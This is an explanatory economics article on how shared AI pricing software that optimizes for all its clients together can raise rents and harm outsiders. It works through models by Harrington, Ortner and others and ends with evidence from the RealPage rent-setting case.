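# AI services that optimize for all their clients together, and the cost to outsiders

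## What does it mean to optimize for all clients together?

Many firms now get their prices, bids or hiring shortlists from software that an outside company builds and runs, and competing firms often use the same company. For example, one software company might recommend rents to two landlords on the same street. Some people who find the first building too expensive will rent in the second. When the software calculates the first landlord's rent, it can count only that landlord's income, or it can also count the extra income the second landlord gets when the first charges more. Counting both leads to a higher rent for the tenants.

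The landlords are the clients, meaning that they pay for or use the AI service and receive its recommendations. The software company is a common provider, meaning that its service advises several clients in the same market. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) describes this arrangement for hotels, petrol stations and health insurers. Each firm pays a fee and hands over its data, the provider trains a pricing algorithm on all the firms' data, and each firm decides whether to use the price it receives. An outsider is someone who is affected by the recommendations but is not a client, such as a tenant or a third landlord on the street who sets rents by hand.

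The provider can choose among three objectives. Under an own-client objective, each recommendation maximizes the value to only the client who receives it. Under a pooled objective, the recommendations maximize the total value to all of the provider's clients. A social objective gives weight to both clients and outsiders. The choice matters because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated or charged for them. For example, a landlord who raises the rent benefits a neighbouring landlord, who gains tenants, and imposes a cost on people looking for a home.

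In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw a related distinction for AI systems in general between direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the externalities it imposes, and social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take into account everyone it affects. The pooled objective falls between the two and fits neither neatly. They define the "operator" as whoever creates, operates and controls the system, and note that these could be different parties. With a common provider they usually are, because the company builds and runs the software while the landlord acts on its output. Software that serves all the company's clients together could be directly aligned with the company and misaligned with each landlord it advises.

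### The weight on other clients' profits

One number captures the difference between own-client and pooled advice. The recommendation to client i is the price (or bid, or wage) that maximizes

profit_i + λ × (profits of the provider's other clients)

The internalization weight λ (lambda) measures how much an AI service counts other clients' profits when it advises one client. At λ = 0, the service gives own-client advice, which considers only the recipient's profits. At λ = 1, the advice is fully pooled, and a dollar of profit for a competing client counts as much as a dollar for the recipient.

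The formula predates pricing software. López and Vives (2016) use it in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* for firms whose shareholders also own stakes in competitors, with λ = 0 for independent firms and λ = 1 for a cartel or a full merger. They link the parameter to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 wrote of a coefficient of "effective sympathy" between individuals. Shareholding also illustrates the values in between. Suppose the owner who controls each building holds two thirds of it, plus a silent one-third stake in the building next door. A manager who acts in that owner's financial interest will give the neighbour's profit half the weight of the building's own, so λ = 0.5.

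Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, applies the weight to software. In Australia's electricity market, batteries submit bids through a handful of software providers, and λ measures how far one battery's bids take account of the profits of batteries that use the same provider but belong to other firms. The competitors are linked by the company that operates the algorithm, without any change in ownership.

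λ describes what the recommendations do, whether or not anyone wrote it into the code. A provider could set it explicitly, or it could train its software on total revenue across all clients and get the same result without anybody choosing a number.

### Two landlords, worked through

Let the number of tenants in building i depend on both rents:

q_i = 100 − 2p_i + p_j

Here p_i is landlord i's rent and p_j is the neighbour's, in arbitrary units of money. When landlord i raises the rent by one unit, one tenant moves next door and another leaves the street. The buildings already exist and an extra tenant costs the landlord nothing, so profit is rent times the number of tenants.

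With weight λ, the software picks p_i to maximize

p_i(100 − 2p_i + p_j) + λ p_j(100 − 2p_j + p_i)

Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives 100 − 4p_i + (1 + λ)p_j = 0. The landlords are identical, so both receive the same recommendation p, and the condition reduces to

p = 100/(3 − λ)

| λ | Rent | Tenants on the street | Profit per landlord | Tenants' loss, compared with λ = 0 |
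|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 2,222 | – |
| 0.5 | 40 | 120 | 2,400 | 844 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 1,944 |

The 33.3 in the top row is the competitive price, the price that would arise if each seller set its own price for its own profit. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, use the same kind of linear demand, and their formula for this price gives 33.3 with these numbers. Any higher price is called supracompetitive.

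The weight pushes rents up because one landlord's increase raises the neighbour's profit. If a landlord raises the rent by one unit from 33.3, that landlord loses 2 in profit, while the neighbour gains one tenant and 33.3 in profit. Own-client software counts only the loss, so it leaves the rent at 33.3. Pooled software also counts the neighbour's gain, so it keeps raising rents until the combined profit stops growing, at 50.

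Full pooling leaves the two landlords about 556 better off between them and the tenants about 1,944 worse off. The tenants' loss is measured in consumer surplus, the gap between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay. Most of it is a transfer to the landlords, since the 100 tenants who stay each pay 16.7 more, or 1,667 in total. The other 278 falls on the 33 people who would have rented on the street at the old price and now do not. The landlords collect the 1,667 but lose 1,111 in rent from the homes that now stand empty. The tenants therefore lose 1,389 more than the landlords gain, and nobody receives that difference. Because the empty homes are a loss to both sides, the old objection that effects running through prices merely transfer money, and so should not count as externalities, does not fully apply here.

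The table also shows that as λ rises, further pooling brings the landlords less and costs the tenants more. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 brings the landlords a combined 356 and costs the tenants 844, while moving from 0.5 to 1 brings the landlords only another 200 and costs the tenants another 1,100.

If two neighbouring landlords are both told to charge 50 and one does so, the other would earn the most by charging 37.5. That rent would fill 75 homes and bring in 2,812.5 instead of 2,500, while the neighbour's income would fall to 1,875. The pooled recommendation of 50 is therefore not the best advice for the individual landlord who receives it. The landlord might still accept the arrangement as a whole, because both earn more at 50 than they would at 33.3, but each would earn even more by being the only one to depart from it.

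An observer who has never seen the software can use the same temptation to estimate λ. At a rent of 40, a landlord who cut the rent slightly would gain at a rate of 20 per unit of the cut, and the neighbour would lose at a rate of 40. A landlord who doesn't make the cut behaves as if the neighbour's loss counted at least half as much as the landlord's own profit. Eschenbaum applies this reasoning to batteries that hold back power they could profitably sell. This is one form of conduct test, a statistical test of whether separate or joint profit maximization better fits observed prices or bids. Any such test depends on an accurate estimate of the forgone gain.

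Under a social objective, the software also counts the tenants, maximizing the landlords' combined profit plus some fraction of the tenants' surplus. A fraction of zero gives the pooled rent of 50. A fraction of one half gives 33.3, the same rent as own-client advice, so competition between the two landlords on this street does as much for tenants as a planner who valued the tenants' money half as much as the landlords' money. A fraction of one gives a rent of zero, but only because the model leaves out the cost of building homes.

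### Agreements, shared data and shared models

Price-fixing agreements, the sharing of competitors' data, and two firms' use of the same model can each exist without a pooled objective, though people often confuse them with one.

Clients make an agreement by talking to one another, or by each going along with a plan on the understanding that the rest will too. If they coordinate through a shared supplier, lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke agreement, with the supplier as the hub. Two landlords could agree by telephone to fix a rent of 50, without any software. A provider could also recommend 50 to both without either of them knowing how it arrived at the figure. Harrington distinguishes three cases: the provider and its clients may agree to fix prices, they may agree to exchange information with anticompetitive results, or the provider may cause harm alone, without its clients' request, approval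 or knowledge. Harrington writes in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a provider may even have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level in the third case.

Evidence of pooled prices is therefore not by itself evidence of an agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, test whether American apartment rents fit a model of joint profit maximization. They use "coordination" only for prices that fit this model, and they do not detect an act of coordinating or apply a legal definition of collusion.

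Sharing data is harder to distinguish from pooling, because a provider that holds everyone's records has the means to pool and also an innocent reason for prices to change. Suppose the 100 in the demand equation is really 80 in a bad year and 120 in a good one, and only the software can tell which year it is. Own-client advice is then 26.7 in the bad year and 40 in the good one, while pooled advice is 40 and 60. A rent of 40 could therefore be own-client advice in a good year, fully pooled advice in a bad year, or half-pooled advice in an average year, and no one could tell which from the rent alone. Calder-Wang and Kim call it "responsive pricing" when software follows the market more closely for each user's own profit. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an "information effect" from a "collusion effect", and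 point out that in economic theory shared information can change prices without collusion.

Whether sharing data is good or bad seems to depend on the objective of the algorithm that uses the data. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026), in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, compare algorithms that can respond to rivals' demand shocks with algorithms that cannot. In their model, sharing lowers expected welfare when a common third party designs the algorithm and raises it when the firms design their own, though it hurts consumers more in the first case. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* is more favourable to data sharing. It models markets such as rental housing and self-storage, where customers come and go and a full building stops competing, under three regimes: firms that price on their own occupancy, firms that price on everyone's occupancy, and firms that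 maximize profit jointly. Sharing occupancy data increased competition because firms could respond to current conditions instead of average ones. Both models separate data sharing from the question of whose profits the algorithm maximizes, but they are theoretical and make different assumptions, and neither settles the effect of data sharing in general.

Calder-Wang and Kim raise the more telling question of whether rent software uses the demand each user faces alone or the demand all users face as a group. On the two-landlord street, a landlord who alone raises the rent by one unit loses two tenants. If both landlords raise it by one unit, each loses only one. Software that calculates with a loss of two tenants gives own-client advice, and software that calculates with a loss of one gives pooled advice. A provider could switch from the first figure to the second using only public data.

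That leaves correlated choices, which arise when many decision-makers rely on the same model and so make the same decisions and errors. This is usually called monoculture. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms that sell the same good. Each firm uses an algorithm to guess whether a customer will pay full price or needs a discount, and each cares only about its own profit. Suppose each algorithm misjudges one customer in five. If the algorithms are independent, a customer who can afford only the discounted price gets no affordable offer 4% of the time, because both firms have to make the same mistake. If the firms share one algorithm, this rises to 20%. A customer who would pay full price also does worse, because the chance that at least one firm mistakenly offers a discount falls from 36% to 20%.

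Jo and colleagues prove the general version. As long as both firms follow their algorithms, consumers do worse the more the algorithms' errors coincide. Here λ is zero and the firms haven't communicated, so monoculture can raise what customers pay without any pooling. Another of their results makes the distinction slightly less clear. A firm will sometimes pass over the most accurate model for one whose errors coincide more with those of its competitor's model. That firm is still maximizing its own profit, but it is giving up some accuracy to coordinate with its competitor.

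Eschenbaum similarly argues that batteries with the same provider act on the same forecast of scarcity, so their bids rise and fall together even when the software serves each owner separately. Shared software may change what a battery's bid responds to, but the bid should still maximize its owner's profit.

To separate the objective from all three, suppose the second landlord stops being a client, but its rent stays at 50 and the software keeps all the data it has. Own-client advice to the first landlord stays at 37.5. Pooled advice falls from 50 to 37.5, because the sum being maximized no longer includes the second landlord's profit.

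### When outsiders lose and when they gain

Pooling can harm or help outsiders. Own-client advice leaves out how each decision affects other clients and outsiders. Pooling adds the effect on other clients but still leaves out the effect on outsiders. It therefore pushes each client's decision in whatever direction helps the other clients, whether or not that also helps outsiders. Pooling harms outsiders when they benefit from rivalry among clients, but it can help them when that rivalry harms them.

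Optimizing rents for all clients together is harmful because a higher rent helps the landlord next door but hurts the tenant, and competition between landlords had kept rents down. The same is true of hotel rooms and equipment rental, two other markets in which Harrington reports lawsuits over shared pricing software. In each of these markets, the clients sell substitutes for one another's products.

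Pooled advice has the reverse effect on a toll road with two owners, the textbook illustration of the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's theory of goods that buyers must purchase together. Each company owns half of the only road between two towns, and every driver pays both tolls. Suppose the number of drivers is 100 minus the sum of the tolls. The algebra is the same as before except for one sign, and each toll is 100/(3 + λ). Companies that get own-client advice charge 33.3 each, so the trip costs 66.7 and 33.3 drivers make it. Under pooled advice they charge 25 each, so the trip costs 50 and 50 drivers make it. Each company's profit rises from 1,111 to 1,250, and the drivers' surplus more than doubles, from 556 to 1,250. Tolls fall because pooled advice takes into account the profit each company loses when the other's toll drives customers away.

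Traffic is a second case, with drivers as the clients. Suppose a main road takes 60 minutes when everybody uses it and proportionally less when fewer do, while a side road always takes 60. Drivers who choose for themselves all take the main road and spend an hour. If a navigation service advises half of the drivers and minimizes its clients' total travel time, it sends half of those clients down the side road. The main road then carries three quarters of the traffic and takes 45 minutes. The service's clients average 52.5 minutes, and the other drivers spend 45. Wan (2012) proves in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that this pattern holds for any set of parallel roads where travel time rises with traffic at an increasing rate. Groups that route their members to minimize the group's total travel time make everyone better off, and the unaffiliated drivers do best. Even here,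 the pooled advice is not best for every client, since one sent down the side road could save nearly 15 minutes by ignoring it.

The rule includes the word "can" partly because of a result about traffic. Wan's theorem concerns parallel roads between two points. On more complicated networks, groups that minimize their own members' total travel time can make traffic as a whole worse than it would be if each driver chose alone. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) credits this result to earlier work on collusion in congestion games.

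Clients may also make several decisions at once, some of which help outsiders and some of which hurt them. In the model of López and Vives, firms choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers costs, and part of the benefit of each firm's research spills over to its competitors. A higher λ gives firms a reason to produce less, which hurts consumers, but it can also lead them to invest more in research, which helps consumers. When spillovers are small, a higher λ lowers both research and output. In a middle range, research rises but output still falls. Both rise, and consumers gain, only when spillovers are large. López and Vives find much less room for gains when consumers' interests are the only test. A provider that defends pooled advice by saying it makes clients more innovative would have to show that spillovers are large enough for consumers to gain.

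The same recommendation can also help some outsiders and harm others. When the neighbours raise their rents to 50, the tenants lose, but the third landlord, who sets rents by hand, gains because some of those tenants look for a home there instead. The rule has to be applied to each group separately, because an average across all outsiders would hide the tenants' loss.

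## When would a provider gain from pooling its clients?

A provider earns its income from fees, so it gains from pooling its clients only if pooling lets it charge them more. The most it can charge a landlord for software is the difference between the landlord's profit from subscribing and the profit from staying out while the neighbours subscribe. When competing landlords buy the same software, the product, in Harrington and Ortner's phrase, "competes against itself". A provider that softens this competition raises its clients' profits, but it also raises the profit from staying out, because a landlord who doesn't subscribe still benefits from high rents next door.

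### Competitors who hire the same agent

Long before pricing software existed, economists asked whether competitors could reach a cartel's prices by hiring the same agent. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, Bernheim and Whinston (1985) model firms that each decide separately which agent will handle their marketing, what price to charge and how to pay the agent. In one equilibrium, the firms share an agent, charge the collusive price and pay the agent by commission, and no firm would gain by changing its choices alone. Bernheim and Whinston write that the firms in effect "sell out" to a single party, and none has to negotiate with a competitor.

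In the purest form of selling out, one agent would pay each landlord on the two-landlord street a fixed sum and keep all the rent from both buildings. The agent would earn the most with both rents at 50, so acting in its own interest would produce λ = 1.

Sharing an agent doesn't guarantee this outcome. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives a general theory of several parties who separately try to influence one agent. It proves that the parties always get the agent's action at the lowest total cost, but whether that action is efficient depends on a further condition.

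Payment by commission also carries a legal risk, because a provider with a stake in competitors' profits "could effectively act as a cartel manager" (Harrington, 2022). *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* therefore assumes that the provider charges a fixed fee. The question is then whether such a provider, with no agreement with anyone, would still recommend high prices.

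### A fixed fee without an agreement

Harrington and Ortner take up that question for a market of many small firms, which sell similar products in many separate segments. In a segment where the strength of demand is a, a firm that charges p sells

a − bp + dP

where P is the average price of its rivals and b is larger than d. The firms know how common strong and weak segments are but cannot tell which is which, so a firm without the software charges one price everywhere. The provider can tell them apart. It designs a rule that turns the strength of demand into a price, and it charges a fixed fee for access.

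The provider picks the rule and the fee that bring in the most money, subject to two constraints. For clients to subscribe, they must earn at least as much after the fee as they would by not subscribing. For them to follow the advice, they must gain less from overriding a recommendation today than they would lose later.

The numbers from the two-landlord street fit this model if we replace the street with a city of many landlords, each with buildings in every neighbourhood. Let b = 2 and d = 1, with no costs. Half the neighbourhoods have weak demand (a = 80) and half have strong demand (a = 120), and any landlord can subscribe. The table shows average profit per building before the fee.

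| Rule | Rent where demand is weak | Rent where demand is strong | Client's profit | Profit of a landlord who stays out | Highest possible fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-client | 26.7 | 40 | 2,311 | 2,222 | 89 |
| Fee-maximizing | 23.3 | 43.3 | 2,322 | 2,222 | 100 |
| Pooled | 40 | 60 | 2,600 | 2,813 | none |

The pooled rule earns clients the most, but the provider cannot sell it because a landlord who stays out and charges 37.5 everywhere earns 213 more than neighbours who charge an average of 50.

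A small markup fails for the same reason. If the provider added 1.7 to both fee-maximizing rents, each client would earn 53 more, but a landlord who stayed out would earn 56 more, so the fee would have to fall by 3. The landlord who stays out gains slightly more because they can choose the best reply to their neighbours' higher rents, while a client charges what the software recommends.

Harrington and Ortner's formula for the most a client will pay shows the two effects separately. With these numbers it reduces to

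400γ(1 − γ) − (3m − 100)²/8

Here γ (gamma) is how much the rent rises for each extra unit of demand, m is the average rent, and 400 is the variance of demand. The first part is the value of tracking demand, which is largest at γ = ½. The second part is a client's loss when the average rent differs from the competitive one. This loss is zero only at m = 33.3, so the provider adds no markup on average.

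However, the provider makes rents respond more strongly to demand than landlords would if each designed a rule alone. When demand in a neighbourhood is strong and other clients raise their rents, each client earns more by raising its own too, and a provider that designs every client's rule takes this into account. Landlords who stay out cannot exploit the stronger response, because they don't know which neighbourhoods are strong and so can respond only to the average. Under the fee-maximizing rule, rents average 33.3, as at λ = 0, but differ by 20 between weak and strong neighbourhoods, as at λ = 1.

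Tenants still lose an average of 39 per building compared with the own-client rule, while landlords and the provider together gain 11. Tenants in weak neighbourhoods gain 183 per building and those in strong neighbourhoods lose 261. The losses outweigh the gains because rents rise where the most people want to live. Harrington (2022) proves the corresponding result for two firms, and finds that the harm is greater when their products are more alike. Close competitors who designed their own rules would keep prices near cost whether demand was strong or weak, and a common designer removes that competitive pressure.

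Harrington and Ortner disclose that a defendant in private litigation over a data analytics company had retained Harrington, and that nobody connected with the litigation funded or reviewed the paper. Anyone can check the algebra, so the connection matters mainly for the choice of assumptions, and the no-markup result depends heavily on those.

### How the provider gets clients to follow its advice

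A client who receives a recommendation of 43.3 learns that the neighbourhood is strong, and would earn 12.5 more by charging 40.8 instead. In a weak neighbourhood, the recommendation is 23.3 and the client would earn 12.5 more by charging 25.8. Every client is tempted to deviate in this way, and if they all did, prices would no longer respond as strongly to demand.

Harrington and Ortner's provider prevents this by threatening to refuse all future service to any client who overrides a recommendation. The threat is believable because each client is so small that losing one costs the provider almost nothing. But it works only if clients would be worse off without the software, so the provider has to let them keep a little of the 100 instead of taking it all as its fee.

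When clients are more patient, the provider can charge a higher fee and their tenants face more variable rents. If a landlord values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, the provider recommends rents of 23.7 and 43.0, charges 98.8 and leaves the client 1.1. At 50 cents, it has to moderate the rents to 25.1 and 41.6, charge 94.1 and leave the client 2.8. A landlord who cares only about the present will follow only own-client advice.

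Harrington and Ortner assume in their model that clients implement every recommendation, but they acknowledge that this does not fit the evidence on real clients. They quote the US Justice Department's complaint against RealPage, the dominant American supplier of rent-setting software, which put the average acceptance rate for new leases at 40–50%. That figure counts only final rents within 1% of the recommendation; more than 85% of rents were within 5%.

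A provider can also discourage overrides by milder means than expulsion. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, take several examples from the same complaint. RealPage encouraged clients to switch on automatic acceptance. Managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to reject them one at a time, and an attempted override went to a RealPage pricing adviser, who could take the disagreement to a regional manager. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that such obstacles act like a charge for each override, and that in their model a higher charge leads to higher collusive prices.

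### When the provider maximizes its clients' joint profit

The results change if the provider and its clients have agreed to maximize joint profit, a case Harrington studies in *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm*. Clients must still prefer subscribing to staying out, but the provider no longer tries to make that preference as strong as possible. It can support a markup that makes subscribing less attractive, as long as the software is valuable enough to keep clients subscribed.

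The formula for the highest fee shows how far the provider can raise rents. If the software is free and subscribers must follow it, tracking demand is worth 100 per building, and the provider can raise the average rent to 42.8 before a landlord would do better to leave. If demand varied half as much, between 90 and 110, tracking it would be worth only 25 and the limit would be 38.0. If demand didn't vary, the software would be useless and the limit would be the competitive rent of 33.3.

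This is why a more useful algorithm supports a higher markup. A landlord who leaves can undercut the neighbours but has to go back to charging one rent everywhere. The more money the landlord loses by doing that, the further the provider can raise rents before leaving to undercut becomes worthwhile. Good software is therefore no evidence against pooling. In the hub-and-spoke article, Harrington notes that a provider with no useful software would be suspicious, since it would have only coordination to sell. But a provider with excellent software, though it has a legitimate reason to exist, also has more to gain from collusion.

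Harrington argues that such a company would make a better cartel hub than a manufacturer that prints a suggested retail price on the box. The company can adjust the collusive price to each market segment, and because clients regularly send it their prices, it can see almost perfectly which of them are complying.

Sugaya and Wolitzky allow clients to ignore the provider's advice. In their main model, firms sell identical products, the cheapest firm takes the whole market, and only the provider observes demand. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is strong, because the winner gains more sales. Rotemberg and Saloner had earlier predicted that cartels would have to cut prices in booms for this reason. Sugaya and Wolitzky's provider instead hides how strong the boom is. When demand is below a cutoff, it reveals the level of demand and recommends the monopoly price. Above the cutoff, it reveals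 only that demand is high and recommends one fixed price, so no firm learns when undercutting would be most profitable. At every level of demand, consumers pay at least as much as they would if the provider disclosed everything.

Such a cartel needs patient members. Each firm must value next period's profit at least half as much as today's if there are two firms, and at least nine tenths as much if there are ten. The finding that the provider gains from concealment is also less general than the rest of the theory. When products differ and demand is linear, as in the rent example, the provider does best by disclosing everything.

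A more accurate algorithm can hurt or help consumers, depending on what it predicts. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model with linear demand, consumers lose when the algorithm gets better at predicting demand, because prices then rise when people most want to buy. They gain when it gets better at predicting the firms' costs, because prices then vary for reasons unrelated to what buyers want, and buyers can purchase more when prices are low and less when they are high.

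Both joint-profit models assume the provider's objective instead of deriving it from the provider's own interest. Sugaya and Wolitzky concede that a company that sells software to firms one by one may care more about the gap between clients and non-clients than about clients' total profit. They also leave out competition from firms that don't subscribe, which rules out a markup in Harrington and Ortner's model. The papers describe providers in different positions, so they don't contradict each other.

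### What the clients' data adds

The fixed-fee model assumes that the provider knows the state of demand. In practice it learns much of this from clients, and sharing one client's data with another's algorithm also affects prices. For example, software can raise the rent in one building because another is filling up. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal find that such sharing lowers expected welfare only under a common designer, and they attribute this to how closely the designer ties prices together. Sharing data makes prices more sensitive to demand and more alike across sellers, whether or not the sellers share a designer. A common designer strengthens both effects because its objective makes each seller's price respond more to the others' prices. Eschenbaum reports that the price and welfare effects found by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal and by Harrington and Ortner also arise in a model of batteries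 with a common bidding provider.

However, clients may not want to give the provider accurate data. Each landlord has a reason to send whatever report will make the software raise the neighbours' rents. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, work out when competitors will report truthfully to an intermediary that cannot check their reports and cannot charge or punish them.

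If firms compete on price with linear demand and each firm's cost is secret, truthful reports can never change what happens. A low-cost firm earns more on every sale, so it gains the most when its rivals raise prices and has the strongest reason to pose as a high-cost firm. If each firm's demand is secret instead, honest reporting is sometimes possible. The intermediary can reward a firm that admits to weak demand with better information about what its rivals will do, which makes up for the lower prices they will charge. This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

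The obstacle matters most for a provider that relies on what clients choose to tell it. A provider that reads leases and occupancy directly from clients' systems can largely avoid it. Harrington thinks clients are unlikely to supply false data anyway, because doing so would make the software less useful to them.

### Fixed fees and commissions

A provider paid a fixed fee gains from a wider gap between clients and non-clients, while one paid a commission gains from higher total revenue among its clients. If every landlord paid 1% of revenue, the provider would earn 1% of their combined rent. If an extra tenant cost the landlords nothing, the provider would want them all to charge the pooled rent.

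A provider on commission gains from its clients' revenue, though, not their profit, and the difference can work in tenants' favour. Suppose demand is steady at 100 and each tenant costs the landlord 20. Own-client advice is then 46.7 and the rent that maximizes joint profit is 60, but the rent that maximizes total revenue is 50. If each tenant costs 40, own-client advice rises to 60 while the revenue-maximizing rent stays at 50. The provider would then want rents below the competitive level, and its clients would have good reason to ignore its advice.

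A commission gives the provider a reason to pool its clients, but it does not keep them from leaving. In the city of many landlords, a landlord who stays out of the pool earns more than clients who follow the pooled rule, even before those clients pay the commission.

When firms set their own prices, a provider on commission may influence them only through what it reveals about demand. Hickok (2024), in *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design*, studies online platforms that advise sellers this way. Whether the sellers collude or compete, the platform does best to reveal everything it knows, and this is the worst for consumers of all the recommendation systems it could design. The harm comes from sellers knowing more about demand, which an own-client adviser would also want them to know.

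### Which assumptions decide whether outsiders pay

Whether a provider gains from pooling depends mostly on what happens when a client leaves. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the other clients' prices don't change, because one firm among so many doesn't affect the provider's design. With two landlords and steady demand, a provider could recommend a price of 50 while both subscribe and return to own-client advice as soon as one leaves. Leaving would then cut a landlord's profit from 2,500 to 2,222, so each would pay up to 278 for software that gives them no new information. Harrington (2022) rules out such a design, again for reasons of competition law, but notes that a provider might otherwise use it to coordinate prices and charge more. The absence of a markup therefore depends partly on the assumption that the provider obeys the law, and it looks least secure in markets with a few large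 clients.

It also depends on clients knowing what they are buying. Harrington and Ortner assume that firms see the pricing rule before they subscribe, but acknowledge that real providers keep theirs confidential. A landlord who compared profits before and after the whole city subscribed would see a rise from 2,222 to 2,600 and might pay for the pooled rule. That comparison would leave out the 2,813 the landlord could have earned by staying out.

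Competition between providers could protect tenants if landlords who lost access to one company's software could buy equally good predictions from another. The threat of refusing service would then have little effect on them. But a provider with more clients may have better data, and Harrington and Ortner suggest that this could let one company dominate. They leave the effect of competition between providers an open question.

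The gain from pooling also depends on how much spare capacity the clients have. In a model of markets with limited capacity, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) find that firms become poorer substitutes for one another as they fill up. A nearly full building has little room for the tenants its neighbour drives away, so a provider has less rivalry to suppress. By that logic, pooling is worth most when many homes are empty, which is also when competition would otherwise help tenants most.

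The models also predict different effects as more firms subscribe. With a fixed fee and no agreement, clients' prices should respond more to demand, but their average should stay the same. When the provider maximizes joint profit, the average price should rise. Harrington proposes using this difference to test for an agreement.

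## What did shared rent-setting software do to tenants?

Apartment rental in the United States is the best-documented case of competing firms taking prices from a common provider. In 2023, RealPage's software recommended rents for about 4.2 million homes. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this was about a fifth of the homes in American apartment buildings. RealPage's clients often competed within a few streets of one another. In 2022, the news organization ProPublica found that ten management firms ran 70% of the roughly 9,000 apartments on the open market in Belltown, a Seattle neighbourhood. All ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.

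### How the software set a rent

Most public information about how the software works comes from the US Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2025). The complaint's claims about the software remain allegations because RealPage agreed to settle before any court had ruled on the complaint. The complaint covers three products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing product that RealPage bought in December 2017.

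Every night, YieldStar and AIRM clients supplied the rent, discounts, length and status of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage also drew on data from clients of its other property software. According to the Department of Justice, its agreements with clients gave it access to records on over 16 million homes, while YieldStar and AIRM set rents for about 3 million. RealPage also made more than 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents and vacancies. Former employees told ProPublica that a client could not look up an individual rival's private records, but the software used those records to calculate the client's rents.

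Each day the software recommended a rent for every floor plan, such as all the one-bedroom apartments of a certain size in a building. It selected similar buildings nearby and used their signed leases to calculate a market minimum and maximum. It then forecast vacancies and applications, and recommended a change if leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast. It also recommended an increase when rents in the similar buildings rose, even if leasing was on track. It determined the size of a change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, using other landlords' data as well as the client's own.

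The Department of Justice alleges that several features of RealPage's software favored higher rents. The software would recommend a rent above the market maximum but never one below the minimum. It also raised the price of a lease that would end when many other apartments were due to become available, but did not lower the price of one that would end when few were. On a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation included competitors' expiring leases, and it applied even if the manager had overridden the recommended rent. An adviser serving one client alone has no obvious reason to rule out undercutting the cheapest rival, though a cautious designer might add such a floor to guard against bad forecasts. The settlement that the Department of Justice announced in November 2025 requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases.

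Managers had until 9:30 each morning to respond to the recommended rents. By default, the auto-accept setting approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Clients could also choose partial acceptance, which would reduce a recommended 5% increase to 4% if the limit was 4%. RealPage allegedly trained its pricing advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn on auto-accept with a limit of zero, so that later discussions would only be about how high to set the limit. Clients of the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. In at least 683 zip codes, an adviser handled buildings for more than one landlord.

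Former employees told ProPublica that clients adopted as many as 90% of recommendations, about twice the acceptance rate in the complaint. The two figures may measure different things, because the complaint counts only near-exact matches. For example, a manager who objects to one recommendation in ten could still adjust many of the others by 2% or 3%.

ProPublica also reported that landlords earned more by leaving more apartments empty. In 2017 RealPage's chief executive told investors about a client with more than 40,000 units that had aimed to keep its buildings 97% or 98% full. With the software it ran them at 95%, and revenue rose by 3–4%. This is not by itself evidence of pooling, because a landlord who tries to fill every apartment may be charging too little to maximize its own earnings. On the two-landlord street, a landlord who charges 25 while the neighbour charges 33.3 fills 83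 homes and earns 2,083. With own-client advice, that landlord would raise the rent to 33.3, fill 67 homes and earn 2,222.

RealPage disputes the allegations and called such claims "false and misleading" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws* (2024). According to Courthouse News, the company says its software also recommends lower rents and never advises keeping vacant units off the market. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* (2024) reports that RealPage says its products work basically as they did when the government reviewed its purchase of LRO. The company also told ProPublica that its software gives a building's own supply and demand priority over competitors' rents.

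That last point doesn't settle what the software optimized for. Advice meant to benefit one client and advice meant to benefit all clients together can start from the same vacancies and differ only in how many tenants the software expects a rent increase to drive away. In a published FAQ quoted by Calder-Wang and Kim, RealPage says it uses rent data from a variety of sources to help estimate that number. The claim about vacant units is also narrower than it sounds, since a landlord can keep an apartment on the market at a rent that leaves it empty for longer.

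### Rents fell faster in the recession and rose faster afterwards

Calder-Wang and Kim studied what happened to rents, though they had no access to the algorithm. They searched archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and what year each started. They matched these records to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million homes. About a quarter of the buildings and a third of the homes had the software, and all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

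Software that only follows the market more closely should cut rents sooner than a human manager when demand falls, and raise them sooner when it recovers. Software that sets rents for all its clients jointly should push rents up in both downturns and recoveries. The two effects are therefore easier to tell apart in a recession than in a boom, when both lead to higher rents and emptier buildings.

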